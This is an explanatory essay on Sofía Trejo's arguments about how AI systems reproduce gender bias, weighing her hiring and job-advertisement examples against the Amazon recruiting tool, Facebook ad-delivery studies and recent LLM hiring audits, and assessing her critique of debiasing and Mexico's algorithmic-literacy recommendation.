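# Sofía Trejo on gender and bias in artificial intelligence

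## Who is Sofía Trejo, and where are these views set out?

Sofía Trejo is a mathematician who studies the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, a public research centre in Spain. She examines the social, political and economic effects of AI, with particular attention to gender and the Global South (the poorer, mostly once-colonised parts of the world). Trejo argues that AI systems take on gender assumptions from their data, categories and makers. She also argues that removing bias from a system leaves the underlying discrimination in place.

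### Training data, algorithmic bias and feminist AI

The systems Trejo has in mind mostly work by machine learning. Nobody writes out the rules that such a system follows. Its makers give it past examples, and the program adjusts its own numbers until its answers fit them. Those examples are the training data. Suppose a company wants software that picks out candidates for management, and trains it on records of the people who have held management jobs so far. Derechos Digitales (2023), in *Feminist reflections for the development of Artificial Intelligence*, used a case like this one: most of those people have been men and people with white skin, so the software may well go on choosing them. (Derechos Digitales is a non-profit organisation that works on digital rights in Latin America.)

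Many people have usually cleaned, organised, formatted and labelled the training data before any learning starts. In *Hacia un marco feminista para el desarrollo de IA*, a Spanish-language guide to feminist AI that Derechos Digitales developed in 2022, Juliana Guerra stresses that this early work determines the results more than the algorithm's settings do.

Algorithmic bias is a pattern in a system's outputs that systematically disadvantages one group of people. Every statistical system makes mistakes, but a system whose mistakes fall evenly on everyone is not biased in this sense. Enzo Ferrante (2021), in *Inteligencia artificial y sesgos algorítmicos*, pointed to face-recognition systems that perform worse on Black women than on white men, and to programs that repeat gender stereotypes when they translate English into Spanish. The English word "nurse", for example, has no gender, but Spanish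 needs one, so the program has to pick one. Bias can arise without anyone intending it. In another of Derechos Digitales' examples, a government plans its COVID-19 measures with a system trained on self-diagnoses from an app, and so overlooks people who have no suitable phone or connection.

Feminist AI is a looser term. It covers work that designs or judges AI by who holds power over it, who benefits from it and whom it harms. Guerra borrows a set of questions from the researchers Paz Peña and Joana Varon, who want people to ask why a system should be built, whether anyone needs it, who requested it, who gains and who loses, before asking how to build it. One of Guerra's interviewees, the Paraguayan engineer Fernanda Carles, did something similar while mentoring a start-up that had won a competition to make an app against violence towards women. She found that the app collected and stored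 far too much information, and the team had to change it completely. Guerra writes that no AI will produce a more just society by itself. Much of the work in her guide is not labelled feminist.

### From mathematics to the ethics of AI

Trejo studied mathematics at the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM) and earned a doctorate in the subject at the University of Warwick in England, according to *Sofía Trejo*, a profile from the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a body of researchers. She then held postdoctoral posts at Imperial College London and the University of São Paulo.

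By 2020 Trejo was working on AI in Mexico, in an alliance belonging to the National Council of Science and Technology, then the government's research funding body. Víctor Hugo Ábrego, an academic at ITESO, a university in Guadalajara, interviewed her that year. In *Contra la ética utilitaria en la ciencia de datos* ("Against utilitarian ethics in data science"), Ábrego (2020) introduced her as someone who had spent the previous few years studying AI and, unusually for the discipline, questioning what sort of knowledge mass data processing can yield.

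Trejo's doubts about data seem to predate her focus on gender. She had already looked into several cases when she told Ábrego that she next wanted to study properly how AI affects gender, which she called her research dream. Her doctorate in mathematics helps explain why her criticism begins with the choice of what to count and how to count it, which somebody makes before there is any algorithm. The doctorate does not make her an authority on hiring or gender.

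According to IPIE, Trejo was research leader in 2020 for the ethics group of Mexico's National AI Agenda, a set of proposals for the country's AI policy. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center's notice for *When AI is not the solution*, a 2023 talk, lists her as a co-leader of the whole Agenda, a bigger role. IPIE's version is more specific and probably safer to rely on.

From 2021 to 2022 Trejo sat on the advisory council of the Federal Institute of Telecommunications, then Mexico's regulator for telecommunications and broadcasting. According to the A+ Alliance's *Global Directory*, the institute was going to act in 2023 on her recommendation about critical algorithmic literacy (the public's ability to use, understand and question automated systems). The A+ Alliance campaigns for more inclusive algorithms.

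According to IPIE, Trejo has also taught AI ethics to undergraduates and postgraduates at UNAM and at the Technological Autonomous Institute of Mexico, a private university in Mexico City. The A+ Alliance also mentions courses and workshops outside academia, and efforts to include ethics in the curricula of AI degrees. This work fits the view she gave Ábrego in 2020 that interdisciplinary training in these fields should be compulsory. IPIE also says she has worked on AI projects with Derechos Digitales, the University of Montreal, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, which promotes public understanding of AI, and Women in AI, a non-profit concerned with gender.

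Trejo moved to Barcelona between April 2022 and April 2023. She was an independent researcher and teacher when Guerra interviewed her in April 2022. When she gave her talk at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center a year later, she was on its staff as a "Recognised Researcher" in High Performance Artificial Intelligence within the computer sciences department. IPIE lists the centre as her current employer. Its profile of her is undated but mentions that in 2023 *Forbes Mexico* named her one of the twenty people leading AI in Mexico, so IPIE must have written it that year or later.

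### The Feminist AI Research Network

Trejo is also a member of the Feminist AI Research Network (f<A+I>r). The network dates from 2020 and aims to bring together people who want to build AI on feminist lines, and to promote research and experiments of that kind. According to Derechos Digitales, its leaders as of May 2023 were Women at the Table, a Geneva-based gender equality organisation, and two universities, the Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico and the Tecnológico de Costa Rica. The International Development Research Centre, a Canadian public body that funds research in developing countries, backed the network.

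The network has a branch for Latin America and the Caribbean, and it financed projects there in 2022 and 2023. One group of researchers surveyed Latin American women who do "crowd work", in this case labelling the content that AI companies use as training data. The women had no way to reach other crowd workers, and the researchers proposed a platform that would connect them and recommend tools for building their skills. Virginia Brussa and María Paz Hermosilla managed a project that revised a form Chile had used to plan data science projects in the public sector. Public officials and activists helped revise it at workshops in Rosario, Argentina, in October and November 2022. The new form calls for public participation at the different stages of design and a plan for governing the project.

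Within the network, Trejo led a project with the UNAM researcher Iván Meza Ruiz on interpreters of indigenous languages in Mexico's justice system. The team set out to design a conversational agent (a program that carries out a task through dialogue with its user) for the interpreters, but eventually decided that AI was the wrong tool.

These ties affect how much weight to give the record. The network's Latin American branch supported Guerra's guide. The network also supported a series of public conversations in early 2023 in which Trejo took part, and the A+ Alliance sponsored the interpreters' project. This support is openly disclosed, and research needs funding, but from 2022 onwards the people who questioned Trejo, published her answers and paid for her project largely belonged to one circle and shared its aims. Ábrego's questions in 2020 were friendly too. No sceptic presses Trejo on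 a weak point in any of these exchanges, so any test of her views has to come from elsewhere.

### The interviews, the talk and the paper

The body of work is small, and much of it is in Spanish. The first item is Ábrego's two-page interview with Trejo in the August–October 2020 issue of *Clavigero*, a magazine from ITESO. In it Trejo explains how a system can pick up gender from language, mainly using the example of software that ranks job applicants. The interview addresses gender and AI more directly than the other items do, and it presents her views in her own words.

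*¿Quién controla los sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial?* ("Who controls artificial intelligence systems?"), by Meza, Trejo and Fernanda López, appeared in the Argentine magazine *Revista Anfibia* on 1 June 2021. Guerra cites it for the explanation that AI had advanced so fast because machine learning had matured as a field, enormous quantities of data had become available, and computers had grown powerful enough to process them. Many people would give the same explanation, and because the article is jointly written, it is impossible to tell which parts are Trejo's.

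Guerra interviewed Trejo in April 2022. Trejo was one of seven women in AI or data science whom Guerra interviewed, all with work or roots in Latin America. The guide quotes each of them in short passages instead of printing the conversations, so readers see only the answers Guerra selected, without the questions and in an order that suits Guerra's argument. The passages still matter a good deal because Trejo speaks most directly there about whether engineers should try to remove bias at all.

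On 26 January 2023, Trejo and Meza publicly discussed the interpreters' project with Karla Prudencio, who directed a law degree at a Mexican research centre. They focused on co-design, which means designing a system with the people who will use it or be affected by it. Derechos Digitales later published a text in Spanish, Portuguese and English that combines this conversation with three others. Trejo's part in it is a few lines on how a project and a community should agree on what they share with the world.

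The talk at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center followed on 20 April 2023, in English. Trejo (2023) is the talk's entry in a research repository, under her name alone. Its one-paragraph abstract covers the interpreters' project and the decision against AI, and mentions gender once, in a list of principles.

*When AI is not the solution*, a paper in English by Trejo, García Zúñiga and two colleagues, describes the same project at much greater length. It dates from October 2022 or later, because it describes workshops that the team held that month. Trejo, a mathematician in Barcelona, is the first author, but her co-authors brought knowledge that she would not have had. According to UNAM's *Co-designing technology with indigenous interpreters*, the project's website, Hamlet Antonio García Zúñiga is a linguist who has worked on Mayan translation and interpretation, and Meza specialises in natural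 language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. Gaby León Ortiz is a Mixtec speaker and interpreter who helps coordinate interpretation at CEPIADET, an organisation of indigenous professionals in Mexico.

The four also wrote the paper in Spanish, as *Cuando la IA no es la solución*, and then produced an extended Spanish version so that all the participants could read it and comment. They revised the work in response. The paper cites a 2022 work by Trejo for the claim that private companies dominate AI because it requires so much data, computing power and expertise.

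Only the two interviews, the remarks of January 2023, the talk and that 2022 work count as Trejo's alone, and other people chose what to print from the conversations. Trejo wrote the *Revista Anfibia* article with two other people and the paper with three. Attributing the paper's conclusions to Trejo alone would be unfair to Meza and León Ortiz, and holding her to every sentence in it would be a little unfair to her. There is even less material on gender. The argument about how AI systems come to treat men and women differently is set out mostly in two magazine pages from 2020, when Trejo still described that research as something she hoped to begin.

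## How do AI systems come to reproduce gender bias, according to Trejo?

Trejo told Ábrego that an AI system treats its data as the reality to emulate, so it learns whatever version of reality its makers put in the data. That version is always partial, because somebody with particular opinions has decided what to measure, what to leave out and how to measure it. She gives the example of gross domestic product. Some people would rather judge a society's progress by happiness than by wealth, and the choice changes what counts as progress.

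All of this would apply equally to a census. Trejo is more specific when she describes how gender enters a system through its categories, the wording of CVs, and the software that determines who sees a job advertisement.

### Two genders

If designers define only two genders, Trejo says, the system will put everybody into one of the two. This is true almost by definition for a program that sorts people into a fixed list of labels. She also says many studies describe the trouble such categories cause trans people, and she calls binary classification a form of systemic violence that has become normal everywhere.

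Trejo doesn't name the studies, and her argument covers people with rather different problems. A third gender option would help someone who is neither a man nor a woman, but not a trans woman whom the system classifies as a man, since "woman" is already an option.

Designers also sometimes leave people out instead of forcing them into a category. After a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice over housing advertisements, Facebook's owner, Meta, built a system to bring the mix of people who see an advertisement closer to the mix eligible to see it, and later extended it to job advertisements. According to Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, the system measures the gender gap by adding the difference between men's eligible and actual shares to the same difference for women, then halving the total.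 If men and women are each half of the eligible audience but the advertisement goes 40% to men and 60% to women, the gap is 10%. The calculation leaves out every showing to a user whose gender is unknown, so Meta could show an advertisement to none of those users and still meet its target. This supports Trejo's broader point about categories, though here the system leaves people outside the two genders uncounted instead of misclassifying them.

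Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, read free text and don't need a fixed list of genders. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave seven models identical CVs with gender-neutral names followed by "she/her", "he/him" or "they/them". The models generally rated the "they/them" candidates the best qualified, but in hiring decisions these candidates did not do consistently better or worse than the "he/him" candidates. The researchers suspected that some models hadn't understood the pronouns, so this isn't strong evidence of fair treatment. It does suggest that the two-gender problem comes from particular designs rather than from AI in general.

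### How a CV gives away gender

Trejo's main example is software that ranks job applicants. It preferred men to women with the same abilities, she says, so its designers removed the direct associations with gender. The bias remained, and they found that the software had learned to tell men and women apart by differences in their writing. It had been trained on the CVs of people who had worked at a company where most employees had been men for generations, so it favoured men because they best matched the company's hiring history.

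Word choice acts here as a proxy, a feature that reveals a trait such as gender even when the data no longer includes the trait itself. Some invented numbers, which are not Trejo's, show how this can work.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women once applied to a company, which hired 45 of the men and 5 of the women. A phrase unrelated to ability appears in 60% of men's CVs and 20% of women's.

| | Total | Men with the phrase | Women with the phrase | Share with the phrase |
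|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past applicants | 200 | 60 | 20 | 40% |
| Past hires | 50 | 27 | 1 | 56% |

Nobody at the company cared about the phrase. It is more common among the hires only because men use it more and the company mostly hired men. But the company hired 28 of the 80 applicants who used it (35%) and 22 of the 120 who didn't (about 18%).

Now suppose someone deletes every name and every mention of gender from these records, then trains a model on them. Applicants who used the phrase were nearly twice as likely to be hired, so the model ranks them higher. Another 100 men and 100 women apply, and the company asks for the best 80. The model picks the 80 who used the phrase, 60 men and 20 women, so men are three times as likely as women to be picked even though the model was never given anyone's gender.

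The model's picks are less skewed toward men than the company's past hires (75% against 90%). One phrase is a weak indicator of gender. A model that combined enough clues to identify gender reliably, and used no other information, would be more skewed than the company was. It would rank every man above every woman and pick 80 men.

Trejo's claim that men and women use language differently is broader than necessary for this argument, and she supports it only by saying that social scientists have long known it. The argument would hold if just a few words were more common in one group's CVs.

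### Amazon's recruiting tool

Trejo doesn't name the company in her story, but the story closely resembles one that Reuters broke two years before the interview. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, drew on five anonymous sources familiar with the project. From 2014 a team at Amazon built software that gave applicants one to five stars. The team trained 500 models for different jobs and locations, each to recognise some 50,000 terms from past CVs. By 2015 the company had realised that the software wasn't rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges.

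Amazon edited the programs to treat those terms neutrally, but this didn't guarantee that they wouldn't discriminate in other ways. According to one source, the software favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured", which are the kind of proxy Trejo describes.

Her account differs from Dastin's original report, though. She says the data were the CVs of people who had worked at the company. Dastin reports that they were CVs submitted to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men, so the imbalance already existed among the applicants. He doesn't say that anyone compared men and women of equal ability, or that engineers traced the problem to language after their first fix had failed.

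The tool also often recommended unqualified people, and its results were close to random by the time Amazon shut the project down. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but didn't dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The case is good evidence that a hiring model can pick up gender from wording, though it can't show how much of the tool's bias came from wording or how many women lost a job because of that bias.

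### Who sees the advertisement

People have to know about a job before they can apply for it. Trejo mentions tools that help employers write advertisements in more gender-neutral language, which may encourage more women to apply. But the employer then pays a company such as Facebook or Google to show the advertisement, and that company's software determines who sees it. She says research has shown that advertisements about science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) go to men more often than to women.

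She doesn't say which research, but Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, found this pattern. With a small careers website, they ran the same Facebook advertisement, "Information about STEM careers", in 191 countries. They aimed it at all adults and at first offered to pay at most 20 cents a click. Facebook showed it about 2.5 million times to men and 2 million times to women. The gap was widest among people aged 25 to 54. Smaller tests on Google's advertising network, Instagram and Twitter also reached more men than women.

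Women who saw the advertisement were more likely to click on it than men were (0.167% against 0.131%). This counts against the explanation closest to Trejo's account, that the software had learned from people's behaviour that women weren't interested. Lambrecht and Tucker also checked whether the software might have picked up local prejudice, but the gap was unrelated to women's education, their participation in the workforce or a World Bank index of equality in each country.

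Their own explanation is that advertising to women costs more. Advertisers compete in an automatic auction for each chance to show someone an advertisement. Facebook's recommended bids averaged 45 cents and were about 5 cents higher for women. Shops want to reach women, especially younger women, because women control much of household spending. A careers website that sets the same maximum bid for everyone will therefore lose more of the auctions to reach women. The authors call this evidence suggestive because they couldn't see the other bids or how the software worked.

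So the study confirms the fact Trejo reports but not her explanation of it. If the study's explanation is right, a program that only tries to save its client money will keep a STEM advertisement from women because other advertisers want to sell them household goods. Searching the training data for sexism would not reveal that cause. One could fairly reply that who does the household shopping is itself a matter of gender, and that the software has turned it into unequal access to jobs, but this is still quite different from a system imitating its data.

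The campaign group Global Witness found that Facebook showed advertisements for mechanics mostly to men and those for preschool teachers mostly to women, Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. Global Witness had taken real vacancies and paid Facebook to run them with neutral pictures and wording, a campaign lawyer said in an interview with Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı (*Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, October 2026). Price can't fully explain this pattern either, because if women simply cost more to reach, every job advertisement should reach more men than women.

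Both causes can operate in Meta's auction. Imana and colleagues write that the software multiplies an advertiser's bid by the estimated chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click, and then adds a score for the advertisement's quality. Competition from shops affects which bids win, and stereotypes can enter through the estimate if it is based on how men and women have behaved before. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) cites an earlier audit in which differences in the recipients' qualifications could not explain the gender gap in who saw job advertisements.

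In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook's software discriminates by gender when it shows job advertisements. Dotto reports that Meta's Irish subsidiary had acknowledged that a user's gender can be part of the algorithm, and hadn't refuted that this can promote stereotyping. The ruling isn't legally binding. France's rights watchdog found indirect sex discrimination in October 2025, but Meta rejected the finding, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). Trejo's mechanism therefore looks stronger for advertisements for mechanics and teachers than for the STEM advertisement.

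### Behaviour that becomes new data

Trejo also describes a loop in which people's searches determine which texts they see, and those texts influence how they think and talk. The routes people take to information then become data for the next search system. Users are therefore both the technology's raw material and part of the workforce that maintains it.

She does not measure this, and a loop does not necessarily make a bias grow. Suppose the invented company hires the model's 80 picks and trains a new model on them. Every hire in the new data has the phrase, so the new model will treat it as essential. But if the next applicants resemble the last ones, it will pick 60 men and 20 women again, so the bias will be harder to remove but no larger. A loop might even reduce a bias. For example, software that learned only from clicks should have shifted the STEM advertisement towards women.

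Trejo is more convincing when she says that gender problems build up step by step. If the invented company's advertisement reached 120 men for every 100 women, and everyone it reached applied, the model would pick 72 men and 20 women, raising men's share of those picked from 75% to 78%. Rewording the advertisement would fix neither its uneven reach nor the model's bias, which is her point. In this example, however, the CV model causes most of the imbalance.

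### Language models that prefer women

Amazon's tool and the STEM advertisement are both about a decade old. An employer today might give the CVs to a large language model, trained on a vast range of text rather than one company's hires. Trejo's account implies that the model should still prefer men, since men have long dominated many of the jobs that people write about, but recent audits mostly find no such preference.

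In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested thirteen models for gender bias. They gave the models pairs of CVs identical except for the name, along with about 6,000 real American job postings, and asked whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5, favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. Of the twelve released from 2024 to April 2026, ten favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no gap.

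Gerszberg and colleagues tested older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found that they were about 14% more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men. Yet most of the models recommended lower pay for women, by less than 3 cents on the dollar across all industries, so a model can evidently favour women in hiring and men in pay.

Gender bias varies greatly between models. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) used 332,044 Indian job advertisements and made several mid-sized open-source models choose between a man and a woman with equal qualifications. Ministral chose the woman 1.4% of the time and Gemma 87.3%. Forcing a choice probably exaggerates small preferences, but an employer who picked Ministral would have got software much like that in Trejo's story.

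These results count against the simple version of her account, in which a system copies a male-dominated past and therefore prefers men. Gao and colleagues think the reversal likely comes from the extra training that companies give a model, after it has learned from text, to shape its responses. If so, the companies' later choices outweighed what the models had learned from text. This would fit Trejo's view that a system reflects its designers' decisions, but it would also mean that nobody can predict the direction of the bias from history alone.

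The audits barely test her point about language, because they change only the name on the CV. The model in the invented example would give the same answer if a man's name were swapped for a woman's and the phrase stayed in. The audit would therefore measure no gap, even though the model would pick 60 men and 20 women from real applicants.

A study by Sivakaminathan and Musi comes closer to testing the wording itself. According to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), they found that job postings in male-dominated fields stressed leadership and technical expertise, and that ChatGPT reproduced this gendered framing when assessing candidates.

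## Is removing bias enough, and who should shape AI?

Engineers who find a bias like these usually try to remove it by changing the training data, the model or its outputs until the measured difference between groups shrinks. They call this debiasing. In April 2022, Trejo told Guerra that it helps a great deal to use biases to understand what discrimination exists and how it is being reinforced, rather than try to remove them.

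Trejo argues that focusing too much on bias leads to solutions that don't repair the system and only give it a new justification, because it now seems fairer. That idea of fairness, she adds, did not come from "democracy and consensus". She doesn't say whether "the system" is the software or the society around it, though the argument works better if she means both.

### The case against debiasing

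Guerra prints only a few lines of this argument, so readers have to supply some of the steps. Bias in a system reflects discrimination outside it, so correcting the system removes the bias but not the discrimination. People then regard the corrected system as fair and find it harder to object to. But whoever corrected it decided what "fair" meant, and nobody gave them the authority to decide that for everyone else.

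The first step is only sometimes true. Facebook showed the STEM advertisement to fewer women, probably because women cost more to reach, and most recent language models slightly prefer women when they screen CVs. If we took the second result as evidence about society, we would conclude that employers discriminate against men. Explaining a bias usually requires evidence beyond the bias itself.

Selene Yang, another of Guerra's interviewees, gives an example that fits Trejo's argument better. OpenStreetMap, a world map made by volunteers, listed 10 vending machines for sanitary pads and 1,970 for condoms. Yang concludes that more men than women do the mapping, though the count alone doesn't prove this, since there may also be fewer pad machines to map. Someone could improve the map by quietly adding the missing machines, but then nobody would learn why they had been missing.

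Trejo is right that somebody has to choose what counts as fair. Suppose 100 men and 50 women apply to the invented company from the hiring example, and it wants 60 people. If it picks the same share of each group, it takes 40 men and 20 women. If it picks equal numbers, it takes 30 of each, and a woman's chance of being picked is twice a man's. People defend both rules as fair, but no software can follow both. Marisol Flores Garrido, who teaches at UNAM's campus in Morelia, told Guerra that biases are sometimes conflicts between values, such as privacy and equity. Meta's system has this problem because it leaves out users whose gender it doesn't know, and to include them Meta would have to ask or guess.

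This objection applies just as much to leaving a model uncorrected, since nobody voted for that either. Meta's target also came out of a settlement with the US Department of Justice, so a public authority helped to set it. That falls well short of democracy and consensus, but it is more than a private decision by engineers.

The claim that a corrected system gains a new justification is about how people react, and Trejo gives no evidence for it. Guerra cites the sociologist Ruha Benjamin for the related point that companies make money by labelling their products as low in bias. Guerra also describes a practical limit on debiasing. Machine-learning researchers rely on a shrinking number of large datasets, many of them owned by companies such as Microsoft and Google or universities such as Stanford and Princeton. If someone corrects the data for one project, the owner may not correct the original,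 and everyone else may keep using the flawed version.

### What correction can do now

The obvious reply to Trejo is that people are applying for jobs this year, and studying a woman's rejection does very little for her. If the invented company deletes the phrase that made its first model pick 60 men and 20 women, the model has nothing left to choose by. It will pick more or less at random, so about 40 men and 40 women. Twenty more women get through, although society hasn't changed.

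Real CVs contain many such phrases, so a fix would probably remove only some of the bias, as the designers in Trejo's hiring story discovered. But recent results suggest that companies can shift a bias quickly. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, the model from 2023 gave men about two extra interviews per hundred applications, while most of the later models favoured women. No labour market changes that much in three years, so the researchers' suspected cause, extra training, is plausible.

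This is better evidence that companies can change a bias than that they can remove it, because the largest of the later gaps was three times the size of the old one and in the opposite direction. The audit also did not test a debiasing method directly by comparing the same model before and after debiasing.

Imana and colleagues came closer to doing so in their 2025 study of Meta's system. They ran real advertisements and found that the system reduced the differences between groups but raised the price of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. That is a poor trade-off when the advertisement is for a job or a flat. The researchers then tried a different design, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost, so the loss came from Meta's method rather than from correction itself.

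Correcting bias depends on diagnosing it, because someone has to notice the phrase's effect before anyone can delete it. They can then keep the original results, publish them and ask why the company hired so few women in the first place. Diagnosis and correction conflict only when a company stops investigating once the gap shrinks, or when nobody outside the company can investigate.

The second situation seems to be common. Luciana Benotti, who researches language technology at the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, told Guerra that companies offer students access to data instead of pay. If the company doesn't release the data, nobody else can reproduce the research, and Benotti calls the result propaganda. Without the data, outsiders can't study a bias in the way Trejo wants or check whether a correction worked.

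Trejo's advice is therefore good about where to start, but it would be a bad reason to leave a biased hiring system running uncorrected. She warns against focusing "too much" on bias, which suggests that she might agree.

### Does optimising make AI utilitarian?

Two years earlier, Trejo had made a more radical objection that would apply even to an unbiased system. She told Ábrego that AI systems represent a utilitarian ethics. Utilitarianism is the view that the right action is the one that produces the most total well-being, whoever gets it. Trejo said people should decide which social problems they want to solve by optimisation and which they don't. She also pointed out that statistical systems make mistakes, which can prevent someone from getting a loan or a university place.

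Another invented example illustrates her worry. A bank has 1,000 loan applicants, 900 from a larger group and 100 from a smaller one, and can use either of two models.

| | Mistakes in the larger group | Mistakes in the smaller group | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 45 (5%) | 30 (30%) | 75 |
| Model B | 72 (8%) | 8 (8%) | 80 |

If the bank only wants to make as few mistakes as possible, it will choose Model A, which makes fewer mistakes in total but is wrong about nearly a third of the smaller group. Critics of utilitarianism have long objected to adding up well-being for the same reason, that a better total can leave a few people worse off.

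But a utilitarian wouldn't necessarily choose Model A, because utilitarians count well-being and this bank is counting its own mistakes. If a wrongly refused loan harms people in the smaller group more, perhaps because they have nowhere else to borrow, a utilitarian could well prefer Model B. Much of the software that Trejo criticises maximises something its owner wants, such as clicks, or hires that resemble past ones, and a utilitarian would have many objections to that.

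Optimisation also doesn't have to mean adding everything up. The bank could ask for the fewest mistakes on condition that no group's error rate exceeds 10%, which rules out Model A. Someone who believes people have rights that no overall benefit can override can include those rights as conditions. So we can't conclude that AI is utilitarian just because it optimises; we also need to know what its owners choose to optimise.

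Part of the objection still holds. Somebody has to turn the problem into numbers and pick the 10%, so the question of who gets to choose remains. The table also omits some things an applicant might reasonably want, such as a reason for the refusal or a chance to answer it. Trejo complained to Ábrego that people aren't making a real effort to find solutions and are using these tools to optimise existing processes, including discrimination. One can accept that complaint without accepting her description of the ethics behind it.

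### Who makes AI

Trejo's answer to who sets the target for AI is mainly about companies. She told Guerra that much of the criticism is directed at large corporations and how they develop AI, and she connected this with new ways of creating resources and a new trade in data. According to the paper on the interpreters' project, her 2022 work attributes the companies' dominance to the resources that AI requires.

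Guerra adds a Latin American example from Joana Varon and Paz Peña. IBM, Microsoft, NEC, Cisco and Google are commonly involved in the region's public-sector AI projects, and each project, such as a system for distributing benefits, gives these companies data for their own systems. Varon and Peña think the companies can use countries with weak privacy enforcement as laboratories, usually without being held accountable for the harm.

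In the two interviews as printed, Trejo never directly says how few women work in AI. Her closest remark is that STEM advertisements reach men more often, which concerns the audience for jobs in general. Other people in the guide comment on women's absence. Benotti says that mostly men develop AI, mainly in the United States, and wants a more diverse group involved at every level. Carolina Padilla, who leads data analysis at a Colombian advertising company, says that about 80% of the people who answer her job advertisements are men.

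Guerra also gives figures from the 2017 annual conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main society for research on language technology. Women were 24% of participants and men 70%, with the rest unknown or in another category. One conference from nine years ago is a poor guide to the industry today. The regional figures are even less informative, because the association counted North, Central and South America together. Ximena Gutiérrez, a Mexican researcher in Zurich, told Guerra that language technology has a better gender balance than other technical areas because it is interdisciplinary, which would suggest that women's share in those areas is even lower.

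Having more women on a development team would not necessarily make its software less biased. *Género e Inteligencia Artificial*, a Spanish review of research on gender and AI, lists women's unequal participation and biased data as separate areas of study. This separation makes sense because the invented company's model would have made the same picks whoever wrote the code, provided they used the same records and target. Still, a different team might have asked about the phrase sooner, or refused to treat past hiring as a measure of merit. Yang's vending machines are some evidence for this, since volunteers seem to map what they themselves use.

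Flores Garrido gives an example that points the other way, in which a group of women in Mexico won a prize for feminist AI with a bot meant to detect whether its user was in danger of violence. She welcomed the initiative but found the idea absurd, and she sees many useless tools whose only purpose is to show that women are involved. Benjamin objects to treating diverse teams as a remedy, arguing that if the people with the power to design things differently choose business as usual, they will perpetuate a racist system. None of this measures how mixed teams compare with all-male ones. Fair access to well-paid work is still a sufficient reason to recruit more women, whether or not they write better software.

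### Training and computing power

Trejo told Ábrego that the people who create these tools don't think about what their categories mean or how they affect people, so she wants interdisciplinary training to be compulsory. She also said that the strongest resistance to careless use of AI had come from journalists and non-governmental organisations, because academics often have no incentive to go against their own institutions. She expects universities to make the change, but if she is right about the incentives, somebody outside will probably have to push them.

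Other interviewees in the guide describe the same obstacle. Fernanda Carles, the Paraguayan engineer, wanted to do technical research on social problems but couldn't get support; people advised her to do something more technical that would help the country more. Benotti has met researchers who say ethics is not their problem. She sits on an ethics committee of the Association for Computational Linguistics that wants to hire specialists to teach its members. A course might well help an engineer notice a proxy, but it would be less useful to one who already notices proxies and works for a company that doesn't care.

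As a second remedy, Trejo told Guerra she likes to think Latin American countries could develop joint strategies as a counterweight to the large corporations. She said the countries lack enough computing power and other resources individually but might manage together. The proposal follows from her account of why companies dominate, and she presents it more as a hope than a plan, without specifying costs or institutions.

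Such a project would need more than computers. Benotti says that Argentina has very few AI researchers and that the number is falling as people leave for other countries or for industry. Shared machines would not keep them unless someone also paid them. More computing power would also do little about biases in hiring, where even a model small enough to run on a laptop can learn bias from a company's records. But it could let public universities build and examine larger systems without asking a company for permission.

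### The literacy recommendation

Critical algorithmic literacy is the remedy that got furthest. In June 2022, the advisory council of Mexico's Federal Institute of Telecommunications (IFT), which included Trejo, unanimously approved a text on the subject, *Recomendaciones que emite el Consejo Consultivo del Instituto Federal de Telecomunicaciones* (2022). The A+ Alliance calls it Trejo's recommendation, but it was published as the work of the whole council, with no drafter named.

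The council treats this literacy as both a right and a social need, and extends it to AI's effects on the environment. It avoided the usual term, digital literacy, because it thought people should understand how companies collect data and manufacture devices, not just how to use a phone. The need was urgent partly because 67.8% of respondents to a 2021 national survey had not heard of AI. That figure is surely out of date, since ChatGPT appeared the following year.

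The council made eight proposals. It wanted courses and teaching materials, with special attention to AI in health, work and education. Some of the materials would explain to women, LGBT people, indigenous peoples and other groups how AI systems could affect them and amplify discrimination. The council also asked for better surveys, partnerships with the education ministry and schools, and a more prominent place for this work on the institute's website. These proposals extend Trejo's idea of bias as evidence beyond research, since they would teach the people affected by bias to recognise it.

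The A+ Alliance expected the institute's digital literacy programme to take this up. IFT's plan for 2023 did include some teaching about AI for children, older people, people with disabilities and teachers, and courses for girls and women on robotics and AI "with a gender perspective", but the phrase "critical algorithmic literacy" doesn't appear in it.

IFT's *Informe de resultados*, the report on the 2023 programme that followed, describes no course about AI or algorithms. In April, 54 girls aged 5 to 13 attended two-hour classes, some on programming small robots and the others on staying safe online. Seventeen women completed a course on running a digital business, and others learned about online security. Older people learned to use mobile phones, banking apps and TikTok. These skills are useful, but they are close to the ordinary digital literacy that the council had thought insufficient.

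The institute put the programme's reach at 7,804 people. Almost half of that total consists of 2,273 plays of two online videos and 1,490 people who connected to a WhatsApp security session the institute ran with Meta.

In its plan for the next year, IFT (2024) nevertheless listed AI among the subjects it had taught children in 2022 and 2023, and said the courses for girls had included a gender perspective. The list matches the one in the 2023 plan word for word, so the institute may have copied what it had meant to teach. It could have taught some AI in 2022, but the detailed report for 2023 gives no sign of any AI teaching.

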